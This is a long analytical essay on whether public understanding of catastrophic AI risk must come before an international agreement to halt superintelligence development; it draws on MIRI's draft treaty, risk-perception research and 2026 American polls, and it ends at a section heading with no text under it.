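# Public Understanding of AI Risk and International Agreement: How People Form Views of Catastrophic Technologies and Whether That Makes Compromise Possible

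## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. AI that would do so by a wide margin is usually called superintelligence. Some researchers believe it could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The chance of either is called an existential risk. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes any chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or the world. People who want to slow or stop this work mostly want governments to do it together, because a rival can overtake any country that stops alone.

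Some of them hold that no such agreement will come until the public understands the danger. On this view, governments will not sign a treaty that slows them down, costs them money or weakens their military advantage while their own citizens see no reason for it. If that is right, a campaigner with limited time should educate the public, for example by writing for newspapers, before drafting treaties, but if it is wrong, doing so may waste crucial years. "The public must understand first" can mean several things, depending on which people and which states of mind it refers to.

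### What a country would give up

How much the public has to understand presumably depends on how demanding the agreement is. One demanding example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

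The limits apply first to training, the computation that produces a model. Scher and colleagues measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs). They would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four times the proposed ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation.

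A cap on computation would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself, because better algorithms can achieve the same results with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that would originally have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 81 times as much. They would therefore restrict research as well, which they concede is "normally a bad idea".

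The draft would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a training run in the monitored band would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. If a state or company went ahead anyway, members could impose trade restrictions and visa bans and, in the extreme case, launch narrow cyber or military operations against its facilities.

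Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might steal secrets, industry and financial markets would take losses, and governments would gain some powers that they could abuse. Anything a country gives up in this way is a concession. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, but would "if people, including world leaders, understood the extreme risks".

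### Three readings of "precondition"

That last remark is about what would be enough. The stronger and more common claim is about what is necessary, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI give it its bluntest form. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they argue that society will not stop a suicidal race if it does not know that one is happening. Their reasoning turns on the remedy. Rules that would deal with deepfakes, or even with terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon, look quite different from rules that would prevent superintelligence. A public alarmed about deepfakes will therefore press for rules on deepfakes, and the world is very unlikely to stumble into the right treaty while it thinks about something else. (Whether frank talk of extinction also persuades people is a separate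 dispute.)

"Society" is vague, though, and elsewhere the same writers focus on a much smaller group. In the book site's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine that the leaders of half a dozen major powers, including America and China, have all come to believe they will survive only if nobody builds superintelligence. They think such leaders would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) likewise expected strong enough laws "if and only if" policymakers came to understand the danger. MIRI saw the general public as helpful because regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it.

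Either condition could be met without the other. For example, a few hundred officials could satisfy the one about leaders while voters knew almost nothing. MIRI's later summary of the draft treaty is even less strict, listing an alarming crisis, a popular groundswell and policymakers' own appreciation of the danger as developments that might each prompt rapid action. Going by that summary, even MIRI, the organisation most identified with public warning, does not hold that mass understanding is strictly necessary.

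The milder reading is that public understanding makes an agreement more likely. The best argument for it comes from ordinary electoral politics. Politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts it, and worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may help bring extinction risk onto the legislative agenda. Reed, looking back on the campaign against nuclear weapons, credits activists with creating a climate in which governments could reach major arms reductions. Reed took part in that movement, so this judgement needs checking against the record. The argument about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance also works only if public pressure over one harm can carry over to a treaty about another, and Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that it can.

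Others think mass understanding is unnecessary, or fear the attempt to produce it. Some of them think there is too little time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects that superintelligence may arrive as early as 2028 unless someone intervenes, and concludes that in many scenarios only a pause or sharp slowdown within six to twelve months would avert catastrophe. Jurkovic thinks the routes that could work that fast are pressure on AI companies, lobbying in California and, if a major incident comes first, lobbying in Washington. These routes don't require voters to learn anything first, but none of them is an international agreement, so the argument shows at most that public understanding is unnecessary for a first pause.

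The case for harm is more developed. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published by the policy writer Anton Leicht in September 2025, argues roughly that a mass movement needs a simple, fixed demand, whereas useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Members also cannot see whether they are winning, because a lower risk of extinction is not visible the way a fall in road deaths is. Leicht expects such a movement to drift and stronger populist causes to take it over. He also argues that politicians who suspect donors of manufacturing the outcry start to discount genuine opposition. His example of genuine opposition is the resistance to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike out. He thinks the resistance worked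 because lawmakers believed it was real.

Leicht criticises the organised movement, but he counts the public's existing sympathy as an asset and wants to protect it. Understanding can do harm more directly by encouraging rivalry. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes superintelligence as both a "highly desirable prize" in a contest and an existential danger to whoever loses. Someone who comes to believe that the technology is powerful, but not that it would escape its makers' control, has a reason to race.

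### What "understanding" could mean in a survey

Pollsters can measure at least six things that people loosely call public understanding. The questions below are illustrations.

| Term | What it means | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The person thinks of the danger without prompting | "What are the greatest dangers facing the world?" (with no list to choose from) |
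| Concern | How worried the person is when asked about a named danger | "How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe?" |
| Understanding | The person knows how the danger is supposed to arise, and the main arguments for and against | "Why do some researchers think people could lose control of a superintelligence, and why do others doubt it?" |
| Salience | How much the issue weighs against others | "Which of these issues will matter most to your vote?" |
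| Support in principle | The person favours a policy with no price attached | "Should countries agree to limit the development of superintelligence?" |
| Acceptance of a concession | The person still favours it once the price is plain | "Would you support the agreement if foreign inspectors could enter our data centres?" |

A high score on one measure of public opinion about AI risk is weak evidence of a high score on the others. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) also reports that 85% of those in the survey who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The extinction question measures risk perception, meaning how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, which is closely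 related to concern. A respondent could answer "very likely" without having thought about the matter before, being able to say how it would happen, or letting it affect their vote.

Support in principle is also hard to interpret. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from several countries. In one from July 2023, pollsters gave American voters arguments for both national and international regulation of AI, and 41% preferred international regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. Yet in another survey, 58% of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety, so people may well favour international regulation without expecting it to work. Neither question mentioned what people might have to give up for international cooperation. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that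 small changes in terminology can produce very different answers, so different results in two polls may reflect wording rather than a difference in opinion.

The word "understanding" causes the most trouble. When Soares and Yudkowsky ask whether some nations would reject a ban, they answer, "Not if they understand the threat." By "understand" they mean accept the conclusion that everyone would almost certainly die. They grant that a state might well gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Their definition makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who refuses the treaty can be said not to have understood. The definition in the table allows for people who know the arguments and disagree, such as Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He read the book in advance and remained sceptical that AI is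 on course to cause extinction, but in his endorsement he still calls for "prudent steps" against the worst case.

Shanahan's position also raises the question of how much belief a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues think that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to move governments. That is a judgement about what people ought to do, and only evidence can show whether voters or ministers would give up a national lead at 10%.

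### From information to a signature

If public understanding does lead to an agreement, it has to get there by steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **Information changes how people see the danger.** An experiment would count against this if people who read about the risk, chosen at random, ended up thinking much the same as those who did not, or if the difference faded within weeks.
2. **The changed view acquires political weight.** It has not done so if people who call extinction likely still rank AI near the bottom when they vote.
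3. **Worried people accept concessions.** A conjoint experiment can check this: respondents choose between proposed agreements whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. The link looks weak if the worried turn down inspections or the loss of a national lead as often as everyone else.
4. **Opinion moves the government.** Evidence against it would be a government that holds its course while opinion swings, or one that moves first and brings its public along afterwards.
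5. **Governments that want an agreement reach one.** This breaks if willing governments fail anyway, over distrust or the lack of any way to check compliance.

The fourth link is the easiest to misread because, as Chatham House finds in its work on nuclear weapons, public salience and political salience (the importance that policymakers attach to an issue) shape each other. One of its interviewees described a "commitment trap" in India and Pakistan, where officials tell the public that nuclear weapons are essential to national security and then cannot easily change position. So a shift in public opinion shortly before a treaty does not show that the public caused the treaty. Public attention can also work against an agreement. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made nuclear weapons more salient, and Chatham House notes that this sometimes left people more favourable to having them.

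The fifth depends on more than public opinion in one country. MIRI's draft would require the United States and China to agree on terms that each could get approved at home (political scientists call the range of such terms a win-set). The institutions for negotiating such agreements have also weakened. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* points out that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document, and its negotiators had already cut every mention of AI from the draft.

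Testing the links can show whether informing the public would help get a treaty, but it doesn't directly test whether public understanding is necessary. If information hardly changed anyone's mind, the first link would be broken, but understanding might still be necessary, and a treaty would be less likely. The general rule that understanding is necessary would be refuted if even one government had clearly accepted heavy limits on a dangerous technology after a private briefing or a crisis, while most of its citizens knew little about it. A defender could reply that limiting AI requires larger sacrifices than limiting any earlier technology did. Testing the milder claim, that understanding helps, requires comparing cases with more and less of it, including failed attempts at agreement. Evidence that it harms would have to come from cases in which rising attention hardened a government's position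 or discredited the negotiators.

The size of the concession matters in all of these tests. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its full treaty immediately, and the path it sketches begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments could make that promise while giving up little and without any public interest, so it would be almost no evidence about whether they could later agree to give up a lead in AI.

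## How people judge the danger of an unfamiliar technology

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how non-specialists decide that a technology is dangerous. People rarely look up death rates and instead respond to other features of a hazard, such as whether they chose to face it and whether it could kill many people at once. Information about AI can change how people see the danger only if it relates to a feature they already use to judge hazards. However, most of the research concerns hazards with a track record, and there has been no AI catastrophe to study.

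### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the founding study of the psychometric approach, which measures perceived risk with rating scales. They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans from an online labour market and reported the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

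One group of participants gave a 10 to the hazard they thought least likely to kill anyone and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Handguns received the highest risk score, 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Another group scored benefits the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 hazards on nine seven-point scales.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Average hazard | Loading on "dread" | Loading on "unknown" |
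|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 2.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Immediate to delayed harm | 4.39 | 3.59 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Known to unknown, for the people at risk | 3.59 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.32 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 5.33 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 3.19 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
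| People are calm about it to people dread it | 5.28 | 2.84 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.16 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

The nine scales overlap a good deal. For example, people tend to dread hazards they find uncontrollable. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for such overlaps. A loading is the correlation between a scale and one of those dimensions. Researchers name each dimension themselves, based on which scales load heavily on it. In 2013 two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

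Nuclear power sits about 2.9 standard deviations above the average hazard on the dread axis. Its score on the dread scale is 5.28, which is 2.44 points, or 2.65 standard deviations, above average. Multiplying 2.65 by the loading of 0.90 gives about 2.4. Adding the equivalent products for the other eight scales gives 9.6, and dividing by 3.31, the sum of the squared loadings, gives about 2.9. The same calculation using the last column puts nuclear power only about 0.75 standard deviations above average on the "unknown" axis. It was an outlier on both axes in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked tenth of 30 on "unknown".

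The axes don't match their names exactly. In the 1978 data, the dread scale loaded slightly more on the "unknown" dimension (0.67) than on the other one (0.60), and lack of control loaded mainly on the dread dimension only in later studies. The cleaner division became standard after Slovic summarised the field in *Science* in 1987. He reported that dread mattered most, and that the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation.

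Much of this has been replicated. The order in which people ranked the 30 risks barely changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the analysis again produced two similar dimensions. The effect of the "unknown" dimension is less clear. In 2013, hazards that scored high on it received *lower* risk ratings, because participants gave the highest ratings to things whose dangers everyone knows, such as handguns and smoking. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, newer hazards received higher ratings, but this result is fragile because the model had nine overlapping predictors and only 30 hazards. These findings don't justify assuming that people will fear AI simply because they don't understand it.

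### Why experts ranked nuclear power lower

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how several groups ranked the risk of the same 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th.

The specialists seemed to treat "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. Their ratings closely followed the estimates of annual deaths that the researchers could find for 25 of the hazards, and had no relation to any of the nine scales. Lay ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. The students' and League members' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years.

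Those guesses explain much of the gap. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it at about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year with 100 reactors running. At those odds, the accident adds less than 0.002 deaths to an average year. Someone who measures risk by annual deaths can therefore almost ignore an accident that people can't ignore if they doubt the odds and think it could be 30 times larger.

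Radiation is a purer example because the physical agent is the same in every case. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, describes surveys in which the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, but medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts think the public overrates the risks of nuclear power and waste and underrates those of X-rays and radon. Slovic attributes part of the difference to trust. People who cannot check a danger themselves have to decide whom to believe, and Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, name AI among the risks so complex that laypeople rely on experts and authorities.

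### Feelings, memories and a limited supply of worry

People can judge how risky nuclear power is by how they feel about it, which is easier than assessing the risk itself. They then use the same feeling to judge how useful it is. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic ("affect" means feeling). It predicts that learning about only the risk or only the benefit will change people's views of both, in opposite directions.

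Finucane and colleagues reported such an effect in 2000, and Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read passages that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and then rated all three again. Three of the four predictions held. Participants rated the benefits lower after reading that the risks were high, and higher after reading that the risks were low. They also rated the risks lower after reading that the benefits were high, but reading that the benefits were low did not change their risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that these results do not prove that feelings cause the effect, since people might also infer risks from benefits,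 or benefits from risks, by reasoning.

The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit is more general in some comparisons than in others. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes it as consistent across fields from gene technology to climate change. But neither the 1978 study nor its 2013 repeat found a reliable correlation between hazards' average risk ratings and their average benefit ratings. I think these findings are compatible.

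In those studies, some people rated the risks and others rated the benefits, and a whole population can agree that surgery is both dangerous and valuable. The heuristic concerns how one person's judgments of a technology's risks and benefits are related. If it applies to AI, someone who becomes alarmed about AI will also come to think that a treaty would give up less of value, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot will think AI is less dangerous.

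People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as the availability heuristic. In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans died of each of 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Psychologists often blame vivid news coverage for such errors, but this explanation is disputed. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann found in 2012 that the cases people could recall among their family and acquaintances predicted their estimates of deaths better than their feelings about each risk did. Since no AI takeover has happened, no one can recall a victim, and the examples that come to mind are more likely to be films or the chatbot on their phone.

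People may also have a limited capacity for worry. Elke Weber popularised the idea of a "finite pool of worry", partly from research on Argentine farmers whose concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose. Researchers tested the idea during the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had dropped. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. A new crisis may likewise make AI risk less salient without reducing the concern people report in polls.

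### Dangers without precedent

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people think about human extinction, with 2,507 participants from the American and British publics and British universities. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was far greater, because extinction also rules out all future generations. In the basic version of the experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him.

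The answers changed with the scenario. Nearly half of participants thought extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. About three quarters did when told that survivors would build a far better world. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and don't spontaneously think about the lost future.

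Participants did think that humanity should prevent its extinction, so this is not indifference. It is not plainly a mistake either, because someone who cares mainly about people now alive can consistently think that the first 80% of deaths matter more than the remaining 20%. The difference may hardly matter for an agreement on AI, because a catastrophe that kills most of humanity would already justify large concessions.

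People's concern also grows more slowly than the number of victims. In a survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists dispute how far this result generalises, and Richard Carson's 1997 review found some sensitivity to scale in most such surveys. In a related study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that people gave more to one named child than to a cause described with statistics, but Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) could not reproduce the effect in a much larger sample.

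The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is firmer. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years and asked where it would stand five years later. Continuing the pattern gives more than 20,000, but most answers were far lower. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms improve threefold each year, which implies an 81-fold gain over four years. Someone who made the same error and extended the first year's improvement in a straight line would expect only a ninefold gain.

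Correcting people's underestimates of growth can change what they support. In three American studies in March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that people underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that helping them see the growth correctly increased their support for social distancing. Unlike disease cases, which are easy to count, AI capability has no agreed unit, so a campaigner would first have to persuade people that a curve showing its growth measures something that matters.

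Terror management theory, which social psychologists developed in the 1980s, holds that people avoid thinking about their own death and, when reminded of it, cling more tightly to their culture and nation. If this is right, talk of extinction might make people less willing to compromise with a foreign rival. In a typical experiment, participants write about their own death and then rate essays that praise or criticise their country. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of these experiments in more than a dozen laboratories and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Chatard and colleagues, who defend the theory, replied that an effect appears if one counts only the laboratories that recruited as many people as planned. The theory is currently too uncertain to support a prediction about AI.

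### Where AI does and does not fit

On the nine scales, superintelligence as its critics describe it would score near nuclear power or beyond it. Nobody outside a few companies would have chosen the risk, nobody could avoid it through personal skill, and it would kill everyone at once. A chatbot would score near the opposite extreme, since people choose to open it, can close it, and seldom think of it as lethal. Because both are called AI, a survey that asks about "AI" combines two very different hazards, and each respondent decides which one to think about.

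*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the largest study covered here in the psychometric tradition, surveyed 1,100 Germans using 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from raising living standards to perceiving humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Across the statements, average risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in average value. A rise in perceived benefit went with a larger change in value than an equal rise in perceived risk (standardised coefficients of +0.710 and −0.504).

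The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks, because averaging over hundreds of people removes most of their disagreements. And if a general liking or dislike of AI drives all three ratings, they will match closely whatever people know. Likelihood had no significant relation to value, which makes sense because an outcome can be both terrible and improbable. The study measured risk directly and left out dread and the other scales, so it does not place AI on the two older axes. Brauner and colleagues do cite evidence on control from a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), whose participants felt powerless over how AI develops and thought governments and companies would decide.

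The clearest difference from the nuclear pattern is that many people use AI themselves, at work or at home, while few have ever run a reactor. A meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues (2024) found that people who are familiar with AI built for specific tasks, or who trust it, tend to see less risk in it, while people worried about privacy tend to see more. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study by Oppenlaender and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to see its benefits. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more worried about particular risks. These are correlations, and people who already like a technology are more likely to take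 it up.

As with nuclear power, AI specialists are on average calmer than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) summarises a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 authors of AI publications, in which the specialists were significantly more optimistic, especially about medical care, the economy and education. But with AI, some of the most prominent warnings of extinction come from researchers in the field. They cannot settle how dangerous the technology is by citing annual deaths, as risk assessors did in the 1970s, because no such catastrophe has happened.

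People do not always want to reduce a risk they consider high. In the 1978 study, the riskier people thought a hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups). In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was significant. Participants that year rated handguns the deadliest item on the list but found the current level of risk from them about acceptable. The 2013 result is uncertain because the study had only 75 participants, and many of the hazards had become safer since 1978.

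Seeing more risk in AI has been linked both to support for restricting it and to support for its military use. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and even banning some advanced systems. Support for such rules was also higher among people who trusted government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. In nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that people who saw more risk in AI were more favourable to its military use, although the researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. They suggest that some respondents expect other states to build such weapons anyway, and that others may call AI risky simply because they think it is powerful.

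## What publics believe about catastrophic AI risk

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival when a pollster asks about that danger directly. About one in three bring up AI themselves when asked an open-ended question about what could wipe out humanity. Commentators often quote either figure as "what the public believes", although the first measures concern and the second measures awareness.

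### American polls in 2026

Three national polls on AI risk came out in the second half of September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on an online poll that Public First ran for Politico. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want development to slow down but not stop. Quinnipiac University published the third poll as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Earlier in the year, the magazine The Argument asked registered voters about extinction, as Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

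| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | American adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 American adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
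| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Much of the gap between the headline figures of 73% (Quinnipiac), 63% (Politico) and 27% (The Argument) comes from the milder answers. Almost half of Quinnipiac's 73% are only "somewhat" concerned, and 26 of Politico's 63 points are people who called the risk moderate. Counting only the stronger answers gives 38% for Quinnipiac and 37% for Politico, which are closer to The Argument's 27%. Roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and another third or so grant that it is real when someone raises it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Politico result as a majority in terror, but Public First asked people how big the risk was, and someone can think a risk is moderate without being frightened.

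The wording of the danger probably matters too. In October 2025, 53% of YouGov's respondents said AI was likely to destroy humanity, about twice The Argument's share. Part of the gap may reflect differences between registered voters and adults in general. But a person might also say that AI could "destroy humanity" while imagining a ruined civilisation with survivors, and then deny that humanity would go extinct.

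Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. People using AI to harm humanity was the choice of 52%, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. The 52% may also worry about autonomous AI, since the question forced them to choose. But if people press for rules against the danger they fear most, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect, those rules could target misuse and leave companies free to build superintelligence as long as those companies control who uses it.

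About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, and The Express Tribune reports that 26% saw such talk as marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These findings are compatible, because people can distrust an executive and still believe an admission that seems to run against the executive's interests.

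Democrats and Republicans differ less on catastrophic AI risk than on most American political questions. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. But a gap may be opening between liberals and conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this possibility in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, almost unchanged.

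Whether concern has risen overall depends on what people are concerned about. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and then stopped rising: it was 50% in June 2025 and 52% among 3,488 adults in June 2026. On extinction specifically, YouGov (2025) found an increase from 37% who were very or somewhat concerned in March 2025 to 43% that June. With a margin of error of about 4 points on each poll, the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise only just clears it. Daily life with AI and the end of humanity are different subjects, and opinion about them need not move together. (A broad unease about speed is also common: 64% of adults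 said AI was developing too fast in an October poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.)

In Jain's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI in their top two, about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the exact figure uncertain, but belief in the danger seems to have had almost no connection with treating AI as a political priority. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see the effects in their own lives.

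### Asking without mentioning AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, surveys Americans to find out whether they think of AI unprompted. It asks them to "list three events, in order of probability" that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI among the three counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. Each survey had 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

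| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

Because the samples are small, some of the change could be due to chance. The standard error of a percentage (roughly, how far it typically strays from the true figure by chance) is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share and *n* the number of people. With 300 people, it is 2.5 points for a share of 24% and 2.7 points for 34%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points at the usual 95% level. Awareness has therefore very likely risen since December 2025, by an estimated 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17.

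The same calculation gives an interval of about 21 to 33 points for the whole rise since December 2022, so that rise is not plausibly due to chance. It also shows that the increase from 12% to 15% could easily be noise.

The Observatory suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than it did in the previous two years, but the data are also compatible with no acceleration. Awareness rose 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 (0.45 points a month) and 10 points in the eight months after it (1.25 points a month). Both figures depend on the December 2025 survey, and if that survey came out low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. The interval for the change in pace runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points a month, which includes zero.

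None of these intervals accounts for possible systematic errors in the survey. They are calculated as if the 300 participants were a random sample of the population, but the participants had signed up to do online tasks for money. Such people probably use AI more than average and have answered more questionnaires about it. The Observatory also reports that some participants do not take every question seriously and that some contradict themselves, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

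The trend is more reliable than the level, because a bias that stays the same from survey to survey cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. The bias would not cancel out if the participants had changed, for instance because more of them now earn money by rating the output of AI models. Because each participant has to list three dangers, AI can also move up the list when another danger, such as a pandemic, fades from memory, even if people are no more worried about AI than before.

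A less demanding kind of open question names the subject and lets people answer in their own words. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April, then sorted the transcripts. It found widespread concern alongside recognition of AI's potential. Such questions can show what comes to mind when people think about AI, but they can't measure awareness as the Observatory does, because they mention AI first.

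### Why people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

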